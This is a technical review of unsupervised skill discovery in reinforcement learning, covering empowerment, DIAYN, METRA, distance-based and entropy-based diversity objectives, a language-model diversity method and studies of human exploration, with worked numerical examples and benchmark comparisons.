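This test grew out of *empowerment*, the highest mutual information that an agent can achieve between its actions and what follows. In a corner of the three-by-three room, the robot gets 1.5 bits if it chooses all four moves equally often. The corner's empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, which the robot achieves by choosing moves so that it ends up in each of its three possible cells a third of the time. In two moves, the robot can reach all nine cells from the centre (3.17 bits) but only six from a corner (2.58 bits).

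Calculations like these treat a sequence of moves as a single choice made in advance. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, built a grid world where this badly understates the agent's control. A safe corridor leads to an open square with cells arranged like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe on half of the cells, and only up and down on the other half. A wrong move sends the agent to a trap. Moves sometimes fail, so an agent that doesn't check where it is soon makes a wrong one. Measured with fixed sequences, the square has low empowerment, and longer sequences make it lower still. But an agent that reacts to its current cell can cross the square safely, and the agent in the paper learned to reach many different places in it.

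### From empowerment to skills

Gregor and colleagues therefore replaced sequences of actions with skills, which they call options. Each skill is a policy that runs until it stops itself. If $Z$ is the skill, $s_0$ the starting state and $S_f$ the final state, the agent maximises

$$I(Z; S_f \mid s_0) = H(S_f \mid s_0) - H(S_f \mid Z, s_0) = H(Z \mid s_0) - H(Z \mid S_f, s_0)$$

The middle expression is high when the final states vary overall but each skill's final state is predictable. The expression on the right is high when the agent uses many skills and the final state is enough to identify which one it used. The expression on the right is easier to work with because it only requires guessing the skill from the final state, which a classifier called a *discriminator* learns to do.

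The objective also determines how often the agent should choose each skill. In an example from Gregor and colleagues, one skill always leads to one state and two other skills both lead to another. Choosing all three equally often gives 0.92 bits. Choosing the first skill half the time gives 1 bit, the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely outcomes. Their method, *variational intrinsic control*, therefore learns the probability of choosing each skill along with the skills themselves. They also tested it with fixed, equal probabilities in a noisy grid, where the agent learned 30 skills that ended in different small areas.

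Learning how often to choose each skill turned out to be a weakness. Skills that are already easy to recognise earn more reward, so the agent chooses them more often and the others get little practice. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, found that the method soon used only a handful of skills on a simulated running robot. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) adds that the reward is noisy during training because it depends on two estimates that are still changing. Another version of the method doesn't fix the number of skills in advance, but *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that this version's reward is biased in environments with random outcomes and can lead to poor solutions.

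### How DIAYN works

Eysenbach and colleagues' own method, known as DIAYN after the paper's title, chooses every skill equally often throughout training. Its discriminator examines every state along the way, and the agent also earns a reward for acting randomly. The full objective is

$$\begin{aligned}
F &= I(S;Z) + H(A \mid S) - I(A;Z \mid S) \\
&= H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S,Z)
\end{aligned}$$

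The term $I(S;Z)$ is high when the skill determines which states the agent visits. $H(A \mid S)$ is high when the actions taken in each state vary across all the skills. Subtracting $I(A;Z \mid S)$ discourages skills that differ only in their actions. For example, two skills might differ only in how tightly a robot arm grips a cup without moving it, and an outside observer could not see that difference.

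The second line is the same quantity in a form the agent can optimise. The term $H(Z)$ is already at its maximum, $\log_2 N$ for $N$ skills, because the agent chooses the skills equally often. The term $-H(Z \mid S)$ is highest when each state is enough to identify the skill, and $H(A \mid S,Z)$ is highest when each skill acts as randomly as possible.

Nobody can calculate the exact probability of each skill given a state, so the discriminator's estimate $q(z \mid s)$ takes its place. The reward for visiting state $s$ while using skill $z$ is

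$$r = \log_2 q(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z)$$

With four equally likely skills, $p(z)$ is one-quarter. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is $-0.15 + 2 = 1.85$ bits. A blind guess of one-quarter gives a reward of zero, and a probability of 0.05 gives $-2.32$ bits. On average, this reward can't exceed the true mutual information, so a poor discriminator makes the skills seem less distinguishable than they are.

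The term $-\log_2 p(z)$ is the same everywhere, but it matters when an attempt can end early. Without it, no reward could be above zero, so the agent would do best by ending the attempt as soon as possible.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent picks a skill at random and follows it until the attempt ends.
2. The discriminator estimates the skill from each state, and the agent receives the reward above.
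3. The agent adjusts its policy to earn more of this reward while keeping its actions random.
4. The discriminator trains on the visited states, labelled with the correct skill.

Eysenbach and colleagues gave the randomness term a weight of 0.1. The term is meant to push skills apart, since a skill that wanders must stay well away from the others to remain recognisable. They prove that, without this term, two skills in a square grid are optimal if each wanders evenly over its own half. With the term, this solution is only slightly below the optimum, because each skill has to restrict its moves at the border. DIAYN therefore favours short borders, such as a doorway between two rooms.

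### What it learned on simulated bodies

In the 2018 results, simulated robots learned a range of skills without any task reward. A half-cheetah, which is a flat two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, dive, and hop in both directions. A four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line. The discriminator could also be used to make the cheetah imitate a demonstration, by finding the skill most likely to have produced the demonstrated states. This worked for standing upright, flipping and landing on its face, but not for a handstand.

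Later tests suggest that the simulator had helped DIAYN. Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CIC*, point out that the earlier software could end an attempt when the robot lost its balance, so a robot that stayed upright collected more reward if rewards were usually positive. They compared DIAYN on a hopper with an agent that received a constant reward of 1 per step. When falling ended the attempt, the agent with the constant reward hopped better. When every attempt lasted 1,000 steps, both agents scored close to zero on the hopping task, while an agent rewarded for prediction error did better.

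This comparison shows that an agent can learn to balance because of the rule for ending attempts, without any pressure towards diversity. But it covers only one body and measures success by a hopping score, so DIAYN's skills may not all have been alike.

### Perfect scores for near-duplicates

A more basic problem would remain even with perfect training. Suppose the robot has two skills, which it uses equally often. They could make it stand still at two points a millimetre apart, or they could make it run to opposite walls. Leaving aside the starting point that the skills share, a perfect discriminator can name the skill with certainty in both cases. The reward is therefore

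$$\log_2 1 - \log_2 \tfrac12 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

This is the maximum for two equally likely skills, so the objective gives standing still and crossing the room the same score. With $N$ skills, the maximum is $\log_2 N$, and the agent reaches it once no two skills share a state. The objective then *saturates*, meaning the agent gains nothing by making the skills more different. Mutual information depends on the probabilities of the states, not the distances between them, so it would stay the same if every movement shrank to a thousandth of its size.

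Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states can be enough to tell skills apart without making them meaningfully diverse. Gregor and colleagues write that skills leading to very similar states should not count as different, but their objective contains no measure of similarity.

DIAYN's randomness term is only a partial remedy. If random actions move the robot by several centimetres, two skills a millimetre apart will overlap, and the discriminator will confuse them. But the term rewards random actions even if they have no effect. A robot in a corner can choose at random between the two moves that hit a wall, which gives it 1 bit of action entropy without moving.

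Adding skills helps only if they start to run out of space. A thousand skills spaced a millimetre apart fit along one metre of floor and still reach the maximum of nearly 10 bits. The designer can also restrict what the discriminator observes. In one task, Eysenbach and colleagues gave it only the position of the ant's centre of mass, so differences in posture no longer counted. This is the same kind of choice as picking a behaviour descriptor in novelty search, but positions a millimetre apart remain distinguishable. Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *SCALAR* that discriminator objectives can saturate when behaviours differ only subtly, and that more recent methods use distance-based measures instead.

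### Why new states look like failures

The discriminator also discourages exploration. If the robot has four skills and stays in familiar places where the discriminator is always right, it earns 2 bits per step. When one skill takes it somewhere new, the discriminator has no examples from that place and may give all four skills the same probability, so the reward drops to zero. Going there might distinguish that skill very well, but the robot learns to avoid the place before the discriminator has enough examples.

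Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, call this pessimistic exploration. They point out that a discriminator can be unsure because two skills really do visit the same state, or because it has too little data. Only the lack of data is a reason to visit the state again. To separate the causes, they train several discriminators and add a bonus for disagreement:

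$$r_{\text{bonus}} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\right) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n H(q_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the set of probabilities that discriminator $i$ gives to the skills, and $n$ is the number of discriminators. Suppose two discriminators each give two skills a probability of one-half. Each set of probabilities has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does their average, so the bonus is zero. If instead one discriminator gives the first skill a probability of 1 and the other gives the second skill a probability of 1, each set has zero entropy but their average has 1 bit, so the bonus is 1 bit. The bonus shrinks as the discriminators are trained on more data and their predictions become more similar.

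Strouse and colleagues measured success by the *effective number of skills*, which is 2 raised to the average discriminator reward in bits, so an average of 4 bits corresponds to 16 skills, however many labels the agent has. They tested the bonus in a grid of four connected rooms, where a 20-step skill could end in any of 103 cells. Without the bonus, the agent learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With it, the agent explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, reaching about 90 in the best runs. Using several discriminators without the bonus helped only a little.

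In this small grid, a simple bonus for rarely visited cells worked about as well as disagreement, so the agent needed encouragement to explore but not that specific bonus. The type of bonus mattered more in 57 Atari games. Disagreement increased the effective number of skills across the games, while random network distillation did not help significantly and hurt when its bonus was large.

The bonus can run out before every skill has benefited from it. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) explains that the first skills to reach a new area use up the disagreement there, so the others get little bonus for going there. The bonus also doesn't remove near-duplicates. In a grid, skills that end in different places are at least one cell apart, but in a continuous room, two skills that end a millimetre apart add as much to the effective number of skills as two that end at opposite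 walls.

### Is the objective wrong, or only its estimates?

Laskin and colleagues blame the way these methods estimate mutual information, not the objective itself. Most of the methods start from $H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$ and fix $H(Z)$, so no part of the reward directly encourages varied states. They also use few skills compared with the number of possible behaviours. With enough skills, making them all distinguishable would force the states to vary too, but it is hard to train a discriminator to tell so many apart.

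Their method, *contrastive intrinsic control*, describes each skill by 64 numbers, whereas the earlier methods they review use at most 16. Two neural networks turn skills and state changes into lists of numbers, and they train so that each change matches the skill that produced it better than it matches other skills. The agent earns a reward when its latest change is far from its nearest neighbours among earlier ones:

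$$r \propto \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \lVert h - h_i \rVert$$

where $h$ represents the latest change and $h_1, \dots, h_k$ are its neighbours. The method scored 79 percent higher on later tasks than the best previous skill-discovery method. This is weak support for the original objective, though. Laskin and colleagues tried several rewards and settled on this one, which depends on distance, much like the score in novelty search. The success may therefore come from adding a measure of distance and not from estimating mutual information more accurately.

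Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, give a more direct test. They object that the discriminator trains on the agent's current skills but also has to evaluate possible changes to them. Suppose all the robot's skills stay in the northern half of the room, and it considers sending one south. The old discriminator would not recognise that skill in its new location, but one trained on the new set would recognise it immediately. The agent therefore underestimates how diverse the new set would be.

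To avoid this, they give the discriminator information about the policy it is evaluating and train it on slightly altered versions of that policy. Their agent sets all the policy's parameters as a single choice and receives the estimated mutual information as its reward. Trying every combination would be impossible, so the method estimates the effect of changing each parameter separately and then adjusts them all together.

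In a simple square room, Levy and colleagues' agent reached 8.0 nats (natural-log units) of mutual information, or about 2,980 distinguishable skills. Variational intrinsic control reached 4.1 nats, or about 60 skills. DIAYN scored −0.4, which must be a poor estimate because true mutual information can't be negative. When Levy and colleagues stopped giving the discriminator information about the policy, their method also dropped to 4.1 nats. This is good evidence that poor estimates held the earlier methods back.

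The millimetre example applies less to agents with many skills. A small amount of random movement makes very close positions indistinguishable, so an agent with thousands of skills must spread them over much of the room. But an agent with only two skills can still get the full 1 bit without spreading them out, however good the estimate is. The method has also been slow to extend to larger problems because it needs a lot of computation and a model of how the world responds to actions. In these tests, each skill lasted only seven actions in a simple environment.

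### Choosing skills by diversity progress

DIAYN practises all its skills equally often, even when some are easy to recognise and others still need work. Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, apply learning progress to this choice. For the skill in use, the discriminator's error is 1 minus the probability it gives that skill. For every other skill, the error is the probability it wrongly gives that skill. *Diversity progress* is the average fall in these errors over all skills:

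$$DP(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N}\left[\bar e_g(t-\tau) - \bar e_g(t)\right]$$

where $\bar e_g$ is the recent average error for skill $g$ and $\tau$ is the gap between the two measurements. Suppose practising one of three skills reduces the errors from 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. The progress is $(0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/3$, or about 0.13. The agent credits this to the skill it practised and becomes more likely to choose it again.

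In three simulated environments with 20 skills each, the agent did not narrow its practice to a few skills, unlike with variational intrinsic control. On the half-cheetah, its skills looked more distinct than DIAYN's after 100 rounds of training, although both methods eventually learned distinguishable skills. The evidence for faster learning is a visual comparison of trajectories on a two-dimensional map, which doesn't reliably measure the gain. The method also can't push skills further apart once the discriminator recognises them, because the discriminator's errors can't fall any further.

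### Different answers from a language model

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information to make a language model's answers more varied. Variety matters when a user can check several attempts and needs only one to be correct. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Near-identical attempts tend to fail together. By a rough formula in the paper, five attempts whose successes have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only $5/(1 + 4 \times 0.5)$, or about 1.7, independent attempts.

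UpSkill adds a label such as "Strategy 3" to each question and trains the model to answer differently for each label. It needs no separate discriminator, because the model can calculate how likely each word, or piece of a word, would be under every strategy. For question $x$, strategy $z$ and an answer with words $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the reward is

$$r = \sum_t \log_2 \frac{p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'=1}^{N} p(y_t \mid x, z', y_{<t})}$$

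where $y_{<t}$ stands for the words before $y_t$. Suppose the next word has a probability of 0.9 under the chosen strategy and 0.1 under each of four others. The average is 0.26, so the word adds about 1.79 bits. During training, the model usually also earns a reward for a correct answer.

On a small arithmetic puzzle, a model trained in the ordinary way answered correctly 79.3 percent of the time, and four more attempts made no difference. With UpSkill, the success rate over five attempts rose to 89.7 percent, but the rate for a single attempt fell to 39.0 percent. The strategies had specialised in different arithmetic operations, some of which worked for only a few puzzles.

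The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were less clear. Shah and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 problems and tested them on 500 others. The table shows how many percentage points each model's success rate over five attempts changed after this training.

| Model | Reward for correct answers | With the diversity reward added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | +3.8 | +7.0 |
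| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | +5.2 | −9.8 |

For Llama, the diversity reward added only 0.8 points, or four of the 500 problems. Shah and colleagues also tried several training settings and excluded runs that failed to learn, so the best results may overstate what a new user would get. The single-attempt success of the two larger models did not fall as it had in the arithmetic puzzle. But the training did not carry over to HumanEval, a programming test, where Llama did substantially worse than before. More surprisingly, training Qwen on diversity alone, with no reward for correctness, raised its success over five attempts by 5.2 points.

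UpSkill has a version of the millimetre problem, because two answers can express the same reasoning in different words. Each distinctive word can add as much as $\log_2 5$ (2.32) bits to the reward, even if the strategy is already obvious from earlier words, so a long answer in unusual wording could earn a high reward. Shah and colleagues prove that more mutual information guarantees a larger improvement over several attempts, but they assume that any change in a strategy's distribution of answers also changes its chance of success, which excludes strategies that differ only in wording.

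### Empowerment in human players

People also seem to value actions that open up further possibilities. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine two at a time to discover up to 720 items. The game has no external reward, and only 3,452 of about 260,000 possible combinations work.

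The researchers defined an item's empowerment as the number of different items it can help create. Clay and life make a human, which leads to 83 other items, while space and life make an alien, which leads to only one. This measure counts future possibilities, unlike the mutual information that DIAYN maximises, and doesn't depend on whether an observer could identify the player's choice.

Since players don't know the game's rules, Brändle and colleagues used neural networks to estimate which combinations would seem promising based on the words' meanings. They compared each combination a player chose with a random alternative. Empowerment had a weight of 0.38 in predicting the choice, compared with 0.22 for a preference for rarely used items. Players were also more likely to continue after finding an empowering item, but not simply after a successful combination.

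Much of this effect could come from a simpler wish to find combinations that work, since a failed combination creates nothing. When the researchers compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failed choices only with failed ones, empowerment calculated from the actual rules still predicted choices, but with a weight of only 0.08.

Another experiment shows that the strategy depends on players being able to guess what an item might lead to. In a smaller version of the game, 97 people again favoured empowering items. Another 98 played with the same rules but with scrambled pictures and meaningless names, and this preference disappeared.

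In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in Crafter, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. Adults and children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes without a stated goal. In both groups, players who discovered more activities also had higher empowerment scores. However, the researchers calculated these scores from what each player had experienced and treated untried actions as giving little control. Players who tried more actions could therefore score higher even if they weren't seeking empowerment. The study did not test an artificial agent trained to seek empowerment.

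## Diversity as distance and coverage

Two skills earn the maximum discriminator reward once the discriminator can distinguish them, even if both keep the robot within a millimetre of the same spot. One way to avoid this is to reward skills for ending up far from each other, which requires a measure of distance. Another is to reward the set of skills for visiting as many states as possible. Both methods make the robot move, but neither guarantees a varied set of skills.

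### A measure that depends on distance

Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p(s,z)$, the probability of each combination of state and skill, and $p(s)p(z)$, the probability it would have if the choice of skill made no difference. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, replaced the divergence with the *Wasserstein distance*, which depends on how far apart the states are. It treats each distribution as a pile of sand. The distance between two piles is the least work that turns one into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it travels:

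$$\mathcal{W}(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\big[d(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a plan for moving the sand, $d$ is the distance between two points, and $\inf$ picks out the cheapest plan. The *Wasserstein dependency measure* applies this to the two distributions above:

$$I_{\mathcal{W}}(S;Z) = \mathcal{W}\big(p(s,z),\, p(s)p(z)\big)$$

Suppose a robot uses two skills equally often, and the left skill ends at a point $D$ metres to the left of where the right skill ends. In $p(s,z)$, half the probability is on the left point with the left skill and half is on the right point with the right skill. In $p(s)p(z)$, each of the four combinations of point and skill has a quarter of the probability. Turning the second distribution into the first means moving two of these quarters across the gap, which takes $D/2$ of work, provided that switching probability between skills counts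 as a longer move than crossing the gap.

The measure is 0.0005 for points a millimetre apart and 1.5 for points on opposite walls of a three-metre room, 3,000 times as much. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

The result depends on $d$, which the designer has to choose. Ozair and colleagues compare this choice to a prior belief about the task, because the designer makes it before seeing any data.

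### How METRA works

An agent can't search through every plan for moving probability, but the Wasserstein distance has an equivalent form that a neural network can approximate:

$$I_{\mathcal{W}}(S;Z) = \max_{f}\ \big(\bar f_{\text{actual}} - \bar f_{\text{shuffled}}\big)$$

The function $f$ scores each combination of state and skill. Its average score is $\bar f_{\text{actual}}$ when each state is paired with the skill that produced it, and $\bar f_{\text{shuffled}}$ when the pairing is random. A *Lipschitz constraint* on $f$ prevents the scores of two inputs from differing by more than the distance between them. Without it, the network that computes $f$ could give vastly different scores to states one millimetre apart.

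Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, simplify this into a reward for each step. They write $f(s,z)$ as $\phi(s)^\top\psi(z)$, where $\phi$ places each state on a map with only a few dimensions and $\psi$ does the same for skills. They consider only the final state of an attempt, replace $\psi(z)$ with $z$ itself, and choose skills that average to zero, which removes the second average. The robot's displacement on the map is the sum of its steps, so the objective becomes

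$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)^\top z\right] \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert \le 1$$

for every pair of adjacent states, meaning states that are one action apart. Each skill $z$ is now a direction on the map. If $z = (0.6, 0.8)$, a step of one unit in that direction earns 1, a step at right angles earns 0, and a step backwards earns $-1$. The simplification has a cost, because the objective rewards only straight-line movement on the map, which may restrict the variety of behaviours.

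The constraint means that each step covers at most one unit on the map, so if the robot needs at least 30 steps to get from one wall to the other, the walls can be at most 30 units apart. The reward grows with distance, so training stretches the map towards this limit in the directions the skills use. Other differences between states may shrink or disappear. For example, a two-dimensional map of a running robot can represent its position on the floor without recording the pose of each leg.

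Suppose the robot on the line moves up to 10 centimetres per step, and its two skills are $z = +1$ and $z = -1$. If they end at opposite walls, their end points can be 30 units apart on the map, and the objective averages 15. If they end a millimetre apart, a single step separates them, so the objective is at most 0.5. The robot still gains 30 times as much by crossing the room, though the ratio is smaller than it was when distance was measured in metres, because two different states are always at least one step apart.

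The map can also guide the robot to a goal without further training. If the robot is at $(2,1)$ on the map and the goal is at $(5,5)$, the difference is $(3,4)$. Dividing by its length, 5, gives the skill $(0.6, 0.8)$.

### Choosing a distance

METRA belongs to a family of methods that use the same reward but limit the map in different ways. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, limited it using Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of sensor readings. They had noticed that DIAYN, the discriminator method, taught a simulated ant only to strike different poses without moving around, unless a designer restricted what the discriminator observed.

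Euclidean distance treats every reading equally. A robot arm beside an object can therefore travel a long way by this measure just by waving its gripper. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, instead measured how unusual a change is, given what the current skills normally do. For a single reading, their distance is

$$d(s,s') = \frac{(s'-\mu(s))^2}{\sigma^2(s)}$$

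where $\mu(s)$ is the next value that a model expects and $\sigma(s)$ is the typical deviation from it. If the gripper typically deviates by 5 centimetres, a deviation of 5 centimetres counts as 1. If the object typically deviates by 1 centimetre, the same deviation counts as 25. As the robot gets better at moving the object, $\sigma$ grows and the reward for doing so shrinks. In a simulated pushing task, this method learned to move the object in many directions, while DIAYN and the Euclidean method mostly moved the gripper.

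This formula isn't a true distance, but Park and colleagues prove that the constraint automatically replaces it with a true distance that is never larger. The new distance accounts for shortcuts, so if five nudges that count as 1 each have the same result as a shove that counts as 25, the shove counts as at most 5.

*COLLIE* (2026) notes that the limit can be any function of two states. For example, it could compare written descriptions of the states, which might put a lit lamp far from a dark one even though a single action separates them. Each choice of function misses some differences between states.

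| Distance | Behaviour it favours | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Large changes in any sensor reading | Waving an arm can count as much as moving an object |
| Controllability-aware | Changes the current skills rarely produce | A rare but useless jolt counts as a long way |
| Temporal (METRA) | Reaching states that take many steps | Lighting a lamp takes one step, so it counts for little |
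| Language-based | Changes that alter the description | A tight grip and a loose one may share a description |

Another weakness of temporal distance is that it can depend on direction. If the robot can push a ball off a ledge in 5 steps but needs 50 to bring it back, METRA's map can place the two situations at most 5 units apart. Pixel images also cause problems for Euclidean distance, because switching on the lamp may change nearly every pixel, while moving a small object across the room changes only a few.

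Distance also gives little information about how the robot travels. *Skill Disentanglement in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* (Dave and Rueckert, 2025) gives the example of a four-legged robot that has learned only to roll. It covers a wide area, and its skills end far apart, because it rolls in different directions.

Some methods work without a map. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes a reward based on the transport distance between the states that different skills visit. This reward pushes each skill away from its closest neighbour.

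### What METRA learned

Park, Rybkin and Levine tested METRA in five simulated environments. An ant and a half-cheetah received their positions and joint angles. A quadruped, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen received only camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. Attempts did not end when a robot fell, so the robots could not learn to balance just because staying upright prolonged an attempt. Laskin and colleagues suspected that this had happened with DIAYN.

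Of the 12 methods compared, only METRA learned varied ways to move the quadruped and the humanoid around from image input. The Euclidean method learned to move the ant and the half-cheetah but failed with images. Methods that sought novelty or prediction error mostly produced chaotic movements and did not fully explore the floor, even with the ant. Park and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a robot can endlessly find new joint angles without going anywhere. The comparison counted every place a method visited during training, which should have favoured these exploration methods.

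The skills also helped with later tasks. A second policy, which learned to choose among METRA's fixed skills, had the best or nearly the best results on five tasks. METRA also did best on five goal-reaching tasks, where it used its map to choose skills without further training.

These tests suit METRA's strengths. Park and colleagues measured the walking and running robots' coverage by position, and temporal distance tends to reward travelling far. They also coloured the floor so that the robots could infer their location from the images. The results are therefore stronger evidence that METRA's robots travel widely than that they learn varied behaviours, although versions with a fixed list of skills also learned backflips and static poses.

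### Mutual information again

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success. They conclude that METRA's constraint limits the average squared length of a step on the map, not the length of every step, because METRA enforces it with one penalty weight shared by all pairs of states. They measured an average squared length of 0.9884 after long training on the ant, with individual values spread around it.

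If only the average squared length had to stay at or below 1, nine steps with a squared length of 0.5 would allow a tenth of 5.5. That step would be about 2.35 units long, and distance on the map would no longer be a reliable lower bound on the number of steps. However, their analysis omits that METRA's training rule caps the credit for each short step at 0.001. Short steps can therefore do little to offset long ones, and large violations should be rarer than the analysis implies.

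Zheng and colleagues then show that when METRA trains the map, it approximately maximises a standard lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. When they trained the map on this bound directly, the ant covered as much ground as before.

The reward for the policy is different. If $\Delta = \phi(s')-\phi(s)$ is a step on the map, the mutual-information bound would give the reward

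$$r = \Delta^\top z - \ln \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[e^{\Delta^\top z'}\big]$$

where $z'$ is a randomly chosen skill. METRA uses only the first term. With two skills, $+1$ and $-1$, a step of 0.5 in the right direction earns 0.5 from METRA and 0.38 from the full formula. A step of 1 earns 1 and 0.57. If the map allowed a step of 3, METRA would give 3 and the full formula 0.69. The full reward can never exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, which is the familiar limit of 1 bit. Dropping the second term removes the saturation.

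Zheng and colleagues call the second term "anti-exploration", and when they included it in their method's reward, the ant failed to discover skills. Their argument therefore only partly defends mutual information, which works for training the map but fails as the whole reward. In their account, METRA's policy maximises mutual information plus an exploration bonus.

Their method, *contrastive successor features*, trains the map on the mutual-information bound and keeps METRA's reward. It also predicts the robot's total future displacement on the map as a list of numbers. Multiplying this list by any skill direction gives the expected reward for that skill. Across six environments, it performed about as well as METRA overall, though METRA was slightly better at reaching goals with the humanoid.

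The two accounts disagree about how the map should be trained. Park and colleagues argue that a limit based on the number of steps connects the map to the world, and that mutual information is the wrong objective because it ignores distance. Zheng and colleagues argue that it is enough to train the map so that each step reveals which skill is in use. Their experiments suggest that the Wasserstein distance is unnecessary in these environments. But both methods, unlike DIAYN, reward the robot for moving as far as it can along its chosen direction on the map.

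### Spreading out over states

*State-entropy maximisation* rewards an agent for making $H(S)$, the entropy of the states it visits, as large as possible. In a room with a limited number of states, entropy is highest when the agent visits them all equally often. Doing so is reasonable preparation for an unknown task, because the agent neglects no part of the room.

In continuous spaces, methods usually estimate entropy from the logarithm of the distance between each visited state and its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Laskin and colleagues' contrastive intrinsic control bases its nearest-neighbour reward on this kind of estimate.

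Skills can cover states evenly without being repeatable. Suppose a robot in a room of nine cells picks one of nine skills with equal probability. If each skill goes to its own cell and stays there, the final states have an entropy of $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. If every skill instead wanders until it is equally likely to end in any cell, the entropy is the same, but the choice of skill doesn't affect where the robot ends up. The mutual information between the final state $S$ and the skill $Z$, $H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$, is 3.17 bits for the first set of skills and zero for the second. Maximising $H(S)$ alone doesn't limit $H(S \mid Z)$, so it doesn't favour the first set over the second.

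*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports this trade-off in a simple maze. The ten skills learned by contrastive intrinsic control covered the whole maze, but their paths were mixed together. DIAYN's paths were easy to tell apart, but none reached the right-hand side.

### Combining coverage and separation

Xiao and colleagues' own method, SD3, estimates the density $d_z(s)$ with which each skill $z$ visits each state. For $n$ equally likely skills, it rewards a skill for visiting states that the others avoid:

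$$r = \log_2 \frac{\lambda\, d_z(s)}{\frac{1}{n}\left(\lambda\, d_z(s) + \sum_{z'\neq z} d_{z'}(s)\right)}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the average reward equals the mutual information. If one of two skills visits a state nine times as often as the other, it earns $\log_2 1.8$, or 0.85 bits, there. This is close to the maximum of 1 bit, so the robot could again stop at two nearby points. SD3 therefore adds a bonus for states that the current skill has rarely visited. The bonus expands the set of states each skill visits until it overlaps with those of other skills, and the separation reward then pushes them apart. Setting $\lambda$ above 1 weakens the pressure to avoid other skills, so these sets are less likely to collapse.

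The balance between coverage and distinct skills is sensitive to the bonus weight. In the maze, a weight of 0.02 left areas unexplored, while 0.08 scattered the end points of each skill. A weight of 0.04 gave both good coverage and distinct skills.

Researchers often compare such methods on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which has 12 tasks for a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a robot arm. An agent first trains for two million steps without a task reward, then for 100,000 steps on each task. The table gives the average score over the middle half of the runs, as a percentage of an expert's score. Dave and Rueckert's method, HUSD, combines an entropy reward with a reward for statistical separation between skills.

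| Method | Xiao and colleagues | Dave and Rueckert |
|---|---|---|
| SD3 | 77.4% | – |
| HUSD | – | 79.6% |
| Contrastive intrinsic control | 75.2% | 73.8% |
| BeCL (separation by contrastive learning) | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| APT (state entropy only) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| METRA | 61.0% | – |

SD3 leads the next best method by only 2 percentage points, while BeCL's score differs by almost 5 points between the two studies and APT's by more than 5. The studies chose skills differently at the start of task training, which may explain some of the difference. The table therefore doesn't show whether SD3 or HUSD is better. SD3 has a clearer advantage with noisy data. When Xiao and colleagues added noise during the first phase of training, SD3 kept 86 percent of its usual performance on average, compared with 72 percent for contrastive intrinsic control.

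METRA scored low on the benchmark but did well in Park and colleagues' tests. The benchmark includes standing, flipping and reaching with an arm, and skills that move the agent far may be a poor starting point for these tasks.

*AMPED* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often exploration and diversity conflict. Its agent earns rewards for exploration, based on state entropy and random network distillation, and for diversity, based on a contrastive estimate of mutual information. The two kinds of reward pushed the policy's parameters in partly opposing directions in 99.97 percent of training samples for the walker and the quadruped, and in 78 percent for the arm.

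AMPED removes the part of one objective's change that opposes the other's, then adds the two changes. Suppose the change for exploration is $(3,0)$ and the change for diversity is $(-1,1)$. Their sum, $(2,1)$, would make diversity slightly worse. Removing the part of the exploration change that opposes the diversity change leaves $(1.5,1.5)$, and the new sum, $(0.5,2.5)$, improves both exploration and diversity.

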